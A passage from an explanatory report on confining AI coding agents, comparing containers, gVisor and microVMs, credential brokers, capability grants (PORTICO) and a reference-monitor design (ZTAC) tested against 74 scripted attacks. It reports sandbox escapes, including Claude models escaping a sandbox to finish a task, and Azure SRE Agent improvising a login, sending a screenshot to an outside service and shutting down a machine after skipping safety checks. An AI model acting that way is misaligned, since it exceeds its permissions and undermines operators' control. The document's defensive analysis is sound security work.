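The stricter design was fragile, however. If the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left code execution inside the virtual machine. It says the effect on security was minimal, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a fair description of the code, but the loop, which Anthropic wrote itself, is again an outer program that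 a flaw or a persuasive prompt might turn against the host.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are programs on the user's computer that connect an agent to other software or data, out of the virtual machine. They were hard to audit inside it and broke when it was updated. Some couldn't work there at all because they had to talk to databases or other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install, and lets administrators decide which to allow. This move causes a greater loss of protection, because the virtual machine doesn't restrict what a tool server does on the host, even if injected text leads the agent to misuse it.

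In October 2026 Anthropic moved Cowork's virtual machine from the user's computer to the cloud. Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, explains in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) that users disliked how much disk space and battery the virtual machine used and how slow it was, and that closing the laptop stopped the work. Each session now gets its own sandbox in the cloud, and the desktop app fetches any file the agent needs from the user's device. Legouge (2026), in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, reported that the change applied to new tasks on the Pro and Max subscriptions from 6 October, and that users could no longer choose to work only on their own computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* had also announced a merger of the two products.

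An escape from the new virtual machine would first reach Anthropic's servers rather than the user's laptop. But the desktop app now controls which local files the agent receives, which the hypervisor and its mounts used to control. Anthropic's advice to "be wary of custom components" implies that the app deserves more scrutiny than the virtual machine.

Other developers have put the agent's loop either outside or inside the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that send every command from agents such as Claude Code to a Linux sandbox with access only to approved folders and hosts. *Tide* (2026) describes hosted platforms that run the loop inside the microVM, along with the workspace and tools. These platforms serve many customers from one machine, so they need to protect customers from a compromised loop as much as from a bad command.

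### How the tiers compare

The table compares the main options. The start-up times are rough figures from Wang and Zheng, whose own tool, Sandlock, was the fastest. The flaw counts cover the two years to May 2026 and come from *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), which compared five sandbox products on a single server. The counts include potential escapes, which are flaws that could contribute to an escape but for which nobody has published a complete one.

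| Tier | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | Start-up time | Published escape flaws | Main operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Host's | 6 to 30 ms | Not counted | Confines programs on one machine; relies fully on the host's kernel |
| Container | Host's | 300 ms (Docker without administrator's rights) | 4 in runc, a common container engine | Relies fully on the host's kernel |
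| gVisor | The Sentry, an ordinary program on the host | 200 ms | 0 | Slower file access; trouble with some build tools |
| MicroVM | Its own guest kernel | 100 ms (Firecracker) | 2 in Firecracker, 1 in Cloud Hypervisor | Memory overhead; hard to monitor from the host |

Sharing the host's kernel is risky because the kernel has many flaws. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the same two years, compared with 11 in all the sandbox engines combined. Any of the 3,500 that an ordinary program can trigger is a potential problem for a container, while in a microVM most would affect only the guest's kernel. Docker argues that a shared kernel was fine when developers knew what they had put in their containers, but that agents don't fit this model. Docker now sells microVM sandboxes, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the kernel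 figures support it.

The tests on the server mostly produced the same order. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for 28 kinds of information about the host that might be visible from inside. The container product exposed ten and gVisor two, while the three microVM products exposed one or none. The order was less clear in another test, which checked whether a program could reach 14 kernel features and devices that earlier exploits had relied on. It could reach five in gVisor, eleven in the container product and between seven and twelve in the microVMs. A program that can reach a feature can't necessarily exploit it, and in a microVM the feature often belongs to the guest's kernel. Still, the microVMs varied enough that the name of the tier is a poor guide to a particular product. Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their tests into an overall ranking.

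Start-up time matters less than the table might suggest if the agent keeps one sandbox for a whole task. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Sequential file reads slowed by 20 to 40%, but this hardly affected response times because the agent seldom had to wait for a file. Compiling a large program would presumably slow down more. Start-up time matters more in the case Wang and Zheng consider, where each sandbox runs a single 50-millisecond Python command and starting a container or microVM takes longer than running the command.

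Engineers have also made microVMs faster to start. The Firecracker project reports that one host can create up to 150 a second, a figure that Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* repeats. *Readie* (2026) describes a system that starts sandboxes from a small set of saved memory snapshots. In its own tests, this was three times as fast as using a separate snapshot for each request, with the same storage.

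Memory is harder to save than processor capacity. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes the sandboxes that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses to train agents. About 90% of them used no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested, so an operator can pack many onto one server. But a guest kernel with more memory than it needs tends to keep pages it no longer uses, and the waste adds up when sandboxes stay open for a long time.

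Some products also prevent agents from doing ordinary work. Prasakis ran 23 capability tests on five microVM sandboxes. Two passed 19 each, and the other three passed 12 each. One of the two leaders was his own, and he notes that the others were built for different uses. The isolation that confines Cowork's agent also hides its activity from companies' security software, which runs on the host and can't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not live monitoring.

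### Have the standard tools held?

Anthropic says the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp have been dependable in all three products, but the code it wrote around them failed. In Claude Code, three reported flaws let a project's files trigger code before the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by processing those files only after the user consents. In Cowork, a custom network filter let data out through an approved domain.

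This record comes from the company itself, and outside coverage such as InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* relies on it. The record is still unusually informative. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, welcomed it because makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to know how far to trust them.

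The record is weaker evidence for the hypervisors than it first appears. In the network filter case, the filter offered an easier way out than crossing the virtual machine's boundary, so the attack didn't show whether the hypervisor would have withstood a serious attempt. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in July 2026 that researchers had shown how Cowork could get out and reach files on a Mac, a problem Anthropic had partially mitigated.

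Andronchik and Lokhmakov's evidence also qualifies the claim. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor, another microVM monitor, both had flaws published in 2026 of a kind that can let code escape the virtual machine. Public testing has also been uneven. Of the five engines in the study, only gVisor had continuous fuzzing, an automated search for bugs that feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, with results anyone could follow. The researchers found no fuzzer in Firecracker's public code, although AWS may test it privately. Another engine, libkrun, had no published vulnerabilities, which they say is probably because of a lack of searching.

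Their study does support Anthropic's warning about the code around a standard tool. The container product they tested ran its containers in a privileged mode that switched off several of Docker's usual protections, which an operator could restore only by changing the product's source code. Two microVM products had not updated their engines for 399 and 471 days, although the engines' developers had since released fixes for serious flaws. The engines themselves were well maintained. Their developers usually released each fix on the day they disclosed the flaw, and gVisor's released theirs months before disclosure.

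TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four complete sandboxes, two of them built by TNG, against six kinds of attack in September 2026. The results were similarly mixed: none blocked everything, but each did better than no sandbox.

### The dispute over virtual machines

In August 2026, a security firm reported that a cyber-specialised model had escaped from an ordinary virtual machine. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) passed on the firm's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is "not enough" for such agents.

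One reply is to use a virtual machine with fewer devices, such as a Firecracker microVM, as the firm itself recommended. It reported that the same agent could not escape from Firecracker, although it froze the machine. This is encouraging, but it is one firm's test with one model, and Firecracker's recent flaws show that a small monitor can have serious bugs too.

Others expect faster patching to restore the balance between attackers and defenders, because developers can use the same models to find flaws first. That would strengthen the standard tools over time, but a fix protects a machine only once it is installed. For the two neglected products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's study, a faster fix by the engine's developers would have made no difference. Anyone relying on faster patching has to check how quickly the whole product, including the host's kernel, gets updates.

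A more cautious operator can give the agent separate hardware. An attacker who escapes then finds nothing else on the computer, but can still use its network connection. Cowork's move to the cloud gives the user some of this protection, because the agent's code no longer runs on their laptop. Anthropic and its other customers then need protection from that code, which is the problem AWS built Firecracker to solve.

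The last reply is to leave nothing valuable inside. The blogger decodebytes argues that the real threat from agents calls for credentials they never hold, a list of permitted network destinations and a log they can't alter, and adds, "None of that is virtualization." This is good advice for the online shop's cloud key, but the shop's source code has to stay inside and may be worth stealing.

How much the August result matters also depends on the job. *Sandboxing and AI*, by the security engineer akingscote (2026), suggests that off-the-shelf sandboxes may be enough for local coding agents, but that tests of hacking ability need a whole system of controls. In such a test the model is supposed to attack things, and almost everything of value is outside the sandbox. A coding agent usually has no reason to attack its sandbox, and it can already reach much of what it could damage. But the difference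 is one of degree, since Anthropic says it has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. An agent may therefore try to get out even when no attacker has asked it to.

### What would settle the question

The sum used earlier for the online shop makes the disagreement more precise. The two kinds of loss are equal when

P(escape) = P(agent misled or mistaken) × value reachable inside ÷ value outside

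With the invented figures for the broad cloud key, the threshold is 5% × 200,000 ÷ 500,000, or 2% a year. If escapes are rarer than this, the user can expect to lose more from what the agent does inside the barrier than from escapes. With the narrow key, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The example assumed a 1% chance of escape from a container and 0.1% from a microVM, so the container is above this lower threshold and the microVM is below it. The choice of barrier therefore depends on real escape rates, which can't be read from a count of published flaws. Podala Narasimha also reports no measured attack rates and lists them among the open research questions.

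Researchers could measure much of this directly by giving agents the same tasks, credentials and planted injections in a container, in gVisor and in a microVM, and recording whether each loss came from an escape or through a permitted route. They would need to test products both as shipped and fully updated, since the shipped version can lack more than a year of fixes. They would also need to test both ordinary and cyber-specialised models. Each test would need a stated limit on time and computing power, because an attacker who can keep an agent working for hours is more likely to succeed than one who controls it for a single command.

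Such an experiment would still not show how often agents meet a capable attacker. Measuring that would require companies to publish their incidents routinely and record whether anything crossed the isolation boundary in each one. If nearly all losses came through permitted routes, even with plain containers, a stronger barrier would do little for the user of a coding agent. But if ordinary models began to escape from up-to-date containers during normal work, even a developer who had already limited what the agent's key can access would urgently need to move to a microVM.

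## The case for limiting the agent's authority

Other engineers start with the credentials because they expect most of the harm to come from an agent that uses a valid key over a permitted connection, as in the online shop's leak. They would give the agent less authority, and for less time, whether it runs in a microVM, in a container or directly on a laptop. They would restrict the shop's cloud key before strengthening the microVM, but they still want a sandbox, because an agent that can read the developer's password store can take more authority than anyone gave it.

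Some of the best evidence for limiting an agent's authority comes from Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), its engineers' account of what they learned from a year in production, reports four failures, none of which involved an attacker. When an access token expired during a test, the agent worked out the login procedure from its own source code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. When it had to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, it sent the picture to a free online text-recognition service. It found a customer's credential in a code repository, quoted it in its findings and saved it to long-term memory with a note never to use it. In the fourth case, it was supposed to run five safety checks before shutting down a virtual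 machine. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one.

A well-configured microVM would have made the improvised login and the upload harder. Microsoft has since moved the agent's code into a microVM and now blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. But no sandbox would have prevented the shutdown, because shutting down machines was part of the agent's job. Microsoft gives no failure rates, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are.

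### How a credential broker works

A credential broker is a component outside the agent's reach that holds secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* recommends building one as a proxy, a program that relays network requests. In the online shop, the agent would fetch the error logs like this:

1. The developer gives the cloud key to the broker, which runs outside the microVM. The microVM has no other route to the network.
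2. The agent runs a command that asks the cloud provider for the logs. The request contains no key.
3. The broker checks the destination against a list and, in stricter designs, also checks the operation.
4. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and forwards it. Otherwise the broker refuses.
5. The cloud provider checks the key and returns the logs. The broker passes them to the agent and records the request.

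The agent gets the logs but never has the key, so it can't post the key in a public comment, even if the bug report contains instructions to do so. Attackers also can't steal the key from the microVM and use it from another computer.

Encryption complicates the fourth step, since an ordinary proxy can't add a key to a message it can't read. Anthropic describes two solutions. The developer can give the agent a custom tool for each service that passes the request to a program outside the sandbox, which opens its own authenticated connection. Or the broker can decrypt the agent's traffic, add the key and encrypt it again. This works for any web service, but the developer has to make the sandbox trust the broker's certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly.

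Microsoft wanted its broker to work with existing command-line programs, so each program still requests a credential in its usual way but receives a handle, a string that only the broker can exchange for a real credential. A handle is valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. If a program gets a handle for pushing changes to one repository, the broker rejects it for any other repository and for a second push to the same one.

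Microsoft's descriptions differ on whether credentials ever enter the microVM. The engineers' article keeps the real credential entirely outside it. In the product documentation, *Security overview*, a separate identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process inside the microVM. Later, the same page states that the network proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. The documentation calls credential theft "structurally impossible", but that is true only if the proxy attaches every token, because hostile code could copy a token held by the process it runs in. A token for a single tool call would be of little use to a thief, but some of the other types last about an hour.

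### Tokens for one session

Some agents need their own credential inside the sandbox, if only to show the broker which session a request belongs to. When Cowork's virtual machine ran on the user's computer, Anthropic left the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. For each session, the virtual machine got a separate token that allowed less than the user's own login and could be revoked without affecting that login.

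The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| What the sandbox contains | What a thief could take | What a misled agent could still do | How to cut the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own key | All the access the key gives | Anything the key allows | Replace the key wherever the user relies on it |
| A session token | Part of that access, until the token expires | Anything the token allows | Revoke the token |
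| No key, only a route to a broker | No credential that works elsewhere | Anything the broker's rules allow | Change the broker's rules |

A time limit helps most when somebody finds a token long after it was issued, for example in an old log file. Suppose the shop's developer gives the agent 50 one-hour tasks a year. If each token expires when its task ends, the agent has a valid token for only 50 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.6% of the time. But a time limit doesn't stop an attacker who gets the token during a task, because they can misuse it within seconds.

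Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, about a service that runs agents for customers, argues that narrow tokens are not enough, because whoever sets the limits has to guess what a model can't do with a limited token, and the guess becomes less reliable as models improve. In the service's early design, the model's code ran in the same container as the credentials. An attacker who obtained them could have started new sessions without the original restrictions. Anthropic moved many of the credentials into a vault outside the sandbox. A proxy now accepts the session's token, fetches the matching credential from the vault and calls the outside service itself.

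### Joining the name to the permission

A customer once got Tymshare's compiler to overwrite the billing file by typing the file's name. After that, Hardy came to favour capabilities, an idea that handles revive. A capability both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it, and a program can't create one just by knowing the resource's name.

Under a capability system, Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name. No customer had a capability for the billing file, so no customer could have passed one on, and the compiler wouldn't have needed to check. The capability-based systems that Hardy's group built were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms.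 The group had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage.

Miller and colleagues use a forwarder to answer the common objection that nobody can revoke a capability. To lend Bob access to a resource, Alice gives him a capability for a small intermediary that passes his requests along. When she disables the intermediary, Bob keeps his capability, but neither he nor anyone he shared it with can reach the resource through it. A credential broker can revoke an agent's access in much the same way.

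An agent that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy, however. Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked other capability researchers whether anyone had proved that a capability system rules out the problem. William Leslie replied that a programmer can still create it by keeping a deputy's capabilities in a map and letting the client choose one. Miller added that a deputy is safe if it refers to things only by capabilities, and that many normal programs don't do this, though most of them are safe anyway.

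An AI agent closely resembles Leslie's example. It has a list of tools and handles, and a stranger's bug report can influence which one it picks. With capabilities, the developer can only shorten that list.

Each capability also has to be narrow. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still allows too much. The permissions online services commonly offer have the same weakness, since permission to send email isn't limited to a particular recipient or task.

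### Permission that ends with the subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies capabilities to coding agents. It is about permissions that an agent needs for one step but keeps afterwards. Its system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools and decides which calls to allow.

Someone first writes a task contract. In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout option to a program's interface file and carry it through to the serialization file, which converts data for storage or sending. The contract gives the agent the interface file, its test and the command that runs the test. It makes the serialization file available on request, and forbids the packaging notes and all network access. The work then goes through a cycle:

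1. **Request.** The agent asks for the serialization file. PORTICO looks for a rule in the contract that covers the request at this stage of the task, and ignores the model's reasons.
2. **Grant.** PORTICO creates handles for reading and writing the file and offers them to the model at its next turn.
3. **Invoke.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. **Close.** When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the handles and rejects any later attempt to use them.

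Only a trusted event, such as a test that PORTICO launched or a person's decision, can close a grant. The model's statement that it has finished does not close the grant.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that made the same grants as PORTICO at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all ten runs without breaking the contract. The agent then tried to reuse its access after the grant had closed. PORTICO blocked this in all ten runs, and the comparison system allowed it in all ten. In six further cases, planted instructions told a live model to reuse an old handle to write a file, change repository data or contact a network address. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, while the comparison system carried them all out.

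The design almost guarantees these results, since only one of the systems has revocation. They confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice. In the main test on 14 tasks from real software projects, the agent did nothing forbidden under any setup, even with full access.

PORTICO's guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

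- Every tool call has to pass through PORTICO, and the sandbox underneath has to hold.
- PORTICO's catalogue has to list correctly which resources and effects each call involves. This is hard for a command shell, where a single line can do many things, so PORTICO refuses commands it can't classify or requires explicit approval.
- If calls can overlap, PORTICO has to recheck each handle just before the effect. Otherwise an action that it approved before closing a grant could still happen afterwards.
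- The contract has to be right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately made the packaging notes available in a contract, the forbidden access went through.

Revocation also can't erase what the model has already read. If the serialization file had contained a password, revoking the grant afterward would not have kept it from the model.

### Whose identity the agent uses

Developers also disagree about whether an agent should be a principal (an entity with its own identity and permissions) or an extension of its user.

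An agent that logs in as its user starts with all of the user's permissions, and the service's records may not distinguish its actions from the user's. If the agent has its own identity, an administrator can give it fewer permissions, trace what it did and cut it off without affecting anyone else. The agent can also respond to a fault when nobody is logged in. But somebody has to register each agent, answer for it and eventually retire it. Surapani and colleagues warn that if this takes too much work, staff will run unregistered agents on shared keys.

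If the agent is treated as an extension of its user, services can apply the user's existing permissions and refuse anything beyond them. An agent with its own permissions may have some that its user lacks. Under the strict definition of a confused deputy, this was the one condition the shop's agent did not meet, so giving an agent a separate identity can bring back the original problem. The danger is greatest when a team shares the agent. Microsoft warns that a user with few permissions could use the agent's, or add something to its shared memory that changes how it behaves for an administrator. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow a caller's authority but the agent may never widen it.

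Microsoft mixes the two approaches. According to its *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, each agent has its own identity, with either "Reader" or "Privileged" access. A Reader agent that needs to change something asks the user for a temporary increase in access. If the user approves, the system uses the user's credentials for that operation and doesn't keep them, according to Microsoft's security documentation. Anthropic also suspects that the eventual answer will be "a blend of the two".

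A blend makes revocation harder, because an agent may have the same permission by more than one route. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export before the organisation revokes its manager's permission. The export must stop if the agent's permission came only through the manager, but it may go ahead if the organisation had also granted the agent that permission directly. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what would look the same in both cases, so the system also has to keep track of who granted each permission.

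This takes little storage. By their formula, a system with 100 people and agents needs at most about 10,000 bits for each type of permission, compared with 100 bits if nobody could revoke anything. Keeping the record correct is harder, and language models do it badly. In tests by Choi and colleagues, some models wrote invalid records, and some gave wrong answers from valid ones. It makes more sense for ordinary software outside the agent's reach to keep the record.

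### Misusing a key without seeing it

The main objection to this approach is that an agent that can't see a key can still misuse it through the broker. The broker adds the key to any request that passes its checks, and a misled agent's request may look like one the user wanted. The shop's agent can no longer publish the cloud key, but it can still request logs that contain customers' details and post those details in a comment. If the key also permits deletion and the broker checks only destinations, the agent can delete the shop's servers.

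The companies that recommend brokers acknowledge this. Anthropic tells developers to make sure an agent with broad credentials for an approved domain can't use that domain to leak data. Microsoft points out that the response to a legitimate request can also contain secrets, such as a password in a configuration file. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes the secrets it recognises before the model reads the response.

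One reply is to have the broker check operations as well as destinations. The shop's broker could allow queries to the error logs, changes to one branch of the repository and a single comment on the bug report. The agent then couldn't delete a server, though its comment could still contain customers' details. Somebody also has to write these rules for every service, and the agent gets stuck whenever its work needs an operation nobody listed.

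Another reply is to limit authority to the task, as PORTICO does. Santos-Grueiro measured how this affected both forbidden actions and task completion. In scenarios built to tempt the agent, it did something forbidden in 82% of runs under a fixed allowlist and in none of 85 under PORTICO. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because the contract PORTICO enforced also defined what was forbidden. On a set of ordinary coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for the allowlist. A version that didn't grant access on request completed only about a fifth. In a test on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of task and model, while a system that never revoked access succeeded in all 42. Some of PORTICO's grants had closed too early, and some models didn't request new ones.

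In the invented example of the online shop, suppose each task that the agent fails to finish costs the developer 200 dollars in time. At the rate in the ordinary coding tasks, PORTICO would leave about 5 more of the year's 50 tasks unfinished, at a cost of 1,000 dollars. This is far less than the broad key's expected loss of 10,000 dollars a year through a misled or mistaken agent. Narrowing the key cuts that expected loss to 2,000 dollars. At the rate in the additional test on real projects, unfinished work would cost about 2,600 dollars, more than PORTICO could save once the key is narrowed. On these numbers, the developer should narrow the key first and keep per-task grants for unusually dangerous access.

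Fixed rules can't settle every case, because the same operation can be routine on a test machine and disastrous on one that customers depend on. A person can decide whether to allow irreversible actions. Microsoft currently lets its agent read freely, requires approval for every change and blocks deletions. But its engineers concede that if every meaningful action needs approval, the person is still operating the system one click at a time. They are building a separate checker, which they describe as the least settled part of their design, to score each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it, so that only the riskier actions wait for a person. To prevent another mistaken shutdown, the checker would have to detect that two of the five safety checks were missing.

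A sequence of harmless-looking steps can still get past all of these controls. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, neither of which is forbidden by itself. A broker that evaluates each request separately would allow the email, and one that handles only network traffic would have no record of the agent opening the file. Microsoft recently closed a related gap that let an agent carry out an action through one route after the system had blocked it through another.

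## The case for checking every effect at one control point

Strong barriers and narrow permissions both depend on checks that can fail. A check can approve a name, such as a file path or a command, while a later step acts on something else. The agent may also be able to reach the same file by a second, unchecked route. Some engineers therefore want all of an agent's effects on files, programs and the network to pass through one component, which works out what each request will affect before allowing or refusing it.

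Security engineers call this component a reference monitor, an idea from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle behind it, complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access to every protected object. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act.

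A rule in the model's instructions can't serve as the control point. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that the rule reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it should control, so the text can override it. A second model acting as the monitor is also vulnerable, because it reads text that the agent controls.

Many current agents fall far short of this standard. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines four general-purpose agents that run on a user's machine and can install add-ons from strangers. In all four, the code that controls file access runs with the same privileges as the code that processes outside input. An attacker who takes over the input code may therefore be able to bypass the file checks.

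### Fifteen ways to read one file

Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, gives an example from ordinary work. His coding agent edits and builds a program that simulates fluid flow. A few of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

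Roy listed fifteen ways for the protected text to reach the agent and checked which ones his permission rules and his sandbox covered. The two overlapped on two routes, the sandbox alone covered seven, the rules alone covered one, and neither covered the other five. In those five, the agent has an already permitted program read the text: the compiler, a build recipe, the version-control tool, a script that the agent's software runs automatically, or a separate tool server.

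Most of this is inferred from documentation, since Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes. His record of maintaining the rules is more direct evidence. Over five weeks his list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586, although he was still protecting the same two locations. Fifteen commands on the list had been blocked from reading the protected folder but not the protected file, and the last revision fixed this without adding any new commands.

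Roy also considered putting the files under a separate account and allowing the agent only to request builds. This would close the uncovered routes. But the agent needs the compiler's error messages to correct its code, and those messages quote lines from the files the compiler rejects, so a single control point still needs a rule about what it may return to the agent.

### Names and objects

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many of the exploits that researchers disclosed against coding agents in 2025 and 2026 to a mismatch between rules and the operating system. People write rules about names, because models produce names and people can read them, but the operating system acts on objects. File systems allow one file to have several names, so a rule that protects the online shop's password file under one name will miss it under another.

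A path is also not a stable reference to a file, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains, so anyone who can rearrange folders after the check can make an approved path lead somewhere else. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, as was the race that weakened sandboxes like Janus. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, calls the wider pattern "checked once, trusted forever" and treats it as a recurring root cause. Agents make it more dangerous because injected text can lead them to create the misleading paths themselves.

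Commey finds the gap in five places:

- **File paths.** The path in the request leads to a different file.
- **Program arguments.** An allowed program does something quite different when it gets different options.
- **Repository settings.** A version-control tool follows settings stored in the project, and some of them run code.
- **Files for other tools.** The agent leaves a harmless-looking file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, as in most of a series of seven findings by the security company Pillar.
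- **Approvals.** A person approves a request, and the agent uses the approval after the names in it have come to mean something else.

### The cell and the broker

Commey's design, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), aims to close all five gaps. The prototype runs on macOS and puts the agent in a cell, a Seatbelt sandbox that denies almost everything. The agent's process can load its own code, read the key it uses to sign requests, and connect to a broker on the same machine. It can't open a network connection, start another program or read the contents of its own workspace. Commey acknowledges that direct access to the workspace would be faster, but the policy has to cover reads of sensitive files there too.

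The credential brokers described earlier mostly handle network requests, while this one also opens files and starts programs. Suppose the shop's agent asks to read settings.txt, which is really a link to the password file. The broker handles the request in six stages:

1. **Authenticate.** The broker checks the cell's signature and rejects copies of earlier requests.
2. **Resolve.** It follows the link, finds the password file and notes the number by which the file system identifies that file, whatever its name.
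3. **Decide.** It applies the policy to the password file. The policy can allow the request, deny it or require approval.
4. **Gate.** Password files require approval, so the broker holds the request and shows a reviewer the real file. The reviewer also sees the agent's stated reason, but the broker never uses that reason to decide.
5. **Execute.** If the reviewer approves, the broker walks to the file one folder at a time, refuses any link on the way and confirms that it has reached the file it identified earlier.
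6. **Record.** It adds the outcome to a signed log, where it has already recorded the authorization.

The broker can't monitor everything inside a program it starts, such as a Python test script that opens files without sending a request. It therefore runs each program in a second sandbox, generated from the same path rules that it applies to direct requests. Where the sandbox and the broker differ, the sandbox is stricter. A running program can't request approval, so the sandbox blocks any action the broker would have held for review. Programs also get no network access and can't start other programs, so nothing the agent launched can keep running and swap files during a later request. Commey compared the broker and the sandbox on 52 cases, and both behaved as specified in every case, including three where he had deliberately made them differ.

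An approval covers one request from one cell on one resolved object. It expires after ten minutes, and the agent can use it only once. If the agent asks to commit a change (save it in the project's history), the approval also covers the exact content to be saved. The broker resolves the request again before it accepts the approval, and refuses if anything the approval covers has changed.

That still leaves a gap if the approved file refers to other files. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) proposes extending approvals to those files. Commey also concedes that for some operations, such as merging two lines of work, ZTAC's approvals don't yet cover everything that affects the result.

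### Seventy-four attacks

Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, assuming that the attacker already controlled everything in the cell. Each attack had its own check of its actual effect, such as whether a planted secret reached a server or a file outside the workspace changed. All 74 succeeded without a defence, so a failed attack in the other tests meant that a defence had worked.

He compared ZTAC with a tool allowlist, which permits only certain tools, paths and destinations, and with the same allowlist plus a sandbox around the commands the agent runs. He modelled this command sandbox on the ones in current products.

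| Class of attack | Attacks | Succeeded against allowlist | Succeeded against allowlist and command sandbox | Succeeded against ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading paths and repository settings | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Misuse of programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Files left for other tools to run | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network access | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
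| Misuse of approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **74** | **66** | **56** | **2** | **14** |

Two attacks succeeded by disguising a secret in traffic to a permitted destination, which ZTAC is not claimed to prevent. ZTAC blocked the other 58.

The totals somewhat exaggerate ZTAC's lead. The simpler systems have no approval step and don't confine the agent's own process, and they stopped none of the 21 attacks in the last three classes. Without those classes, the command sandbox still let through 35 of 53 attacks, while ZTAC let through 2.

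Commey also removed parts of ZTAC one at a time. Without the cell, all ten attacks that bypass the broker succeeded, which shows why mediation has to be complete. Without the path rules in the second sandbox, seven more attacks succeeded than against the full system. Five more succeeded when the broker judged file requests by the requested name instead of the resolved object. Removing the approval step made the largest difference, with 18 more attacks succeeding. Much of ZTAC's protection therefore depends on a reviewer making the right decision, and Commey didn't study how well reviewers do this.

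ZTAC also prevented some ordinary work. It completed 43 of 46 harmless operations, with eight approval requests that a simulated reviewer always granted. It completed only four of seven longer workflows, while both simpler systems completed everything. The three failed workflows were setting up a separate Python environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing edited files in a single step.

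Speed was less of a problem. A request that does nothing takes 4 milliseconds, mostly to save a record to disk so that nobody can replay the request later. The programs Commey measured took 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds longer with ZTAC. Neither delay is noticeable if the model takes half a second or more to choose its next step.

### Sandlock's division of labour

Commey has not built the second sandbox for Linux, where Landlock can allow a folder but can't exclude particular files inside it. He suggests that a supervising program like Sandlock's might enforce those exclusions.

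Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock to make each decision at the earliest point where it can be made reliably. Some rules can be set before a program starts, such as which folders it may read or which system calls it may never use, and the kernel enforces these by itself through Landlock and seccomp. Other decisions depend on what the program does, such as which server it tries to contact. For these, the kernel pauses the system call while Sandlock's supervisor decides.

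When a program requests a network connection, Sandlock's supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. This avoids the race that undermined earlier sandboxes. If Sandlock can't make a decision without such a race, it refuses the operation.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights and can split a task into stages with different permissions. In the online shop, one stage could read the error logs without network access and pass a summary to a second stage, which could use the network but not open the logs. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock doesn't control what goes through the connection between the stages, so a hijacked first stage could still put customers' details in the summary.

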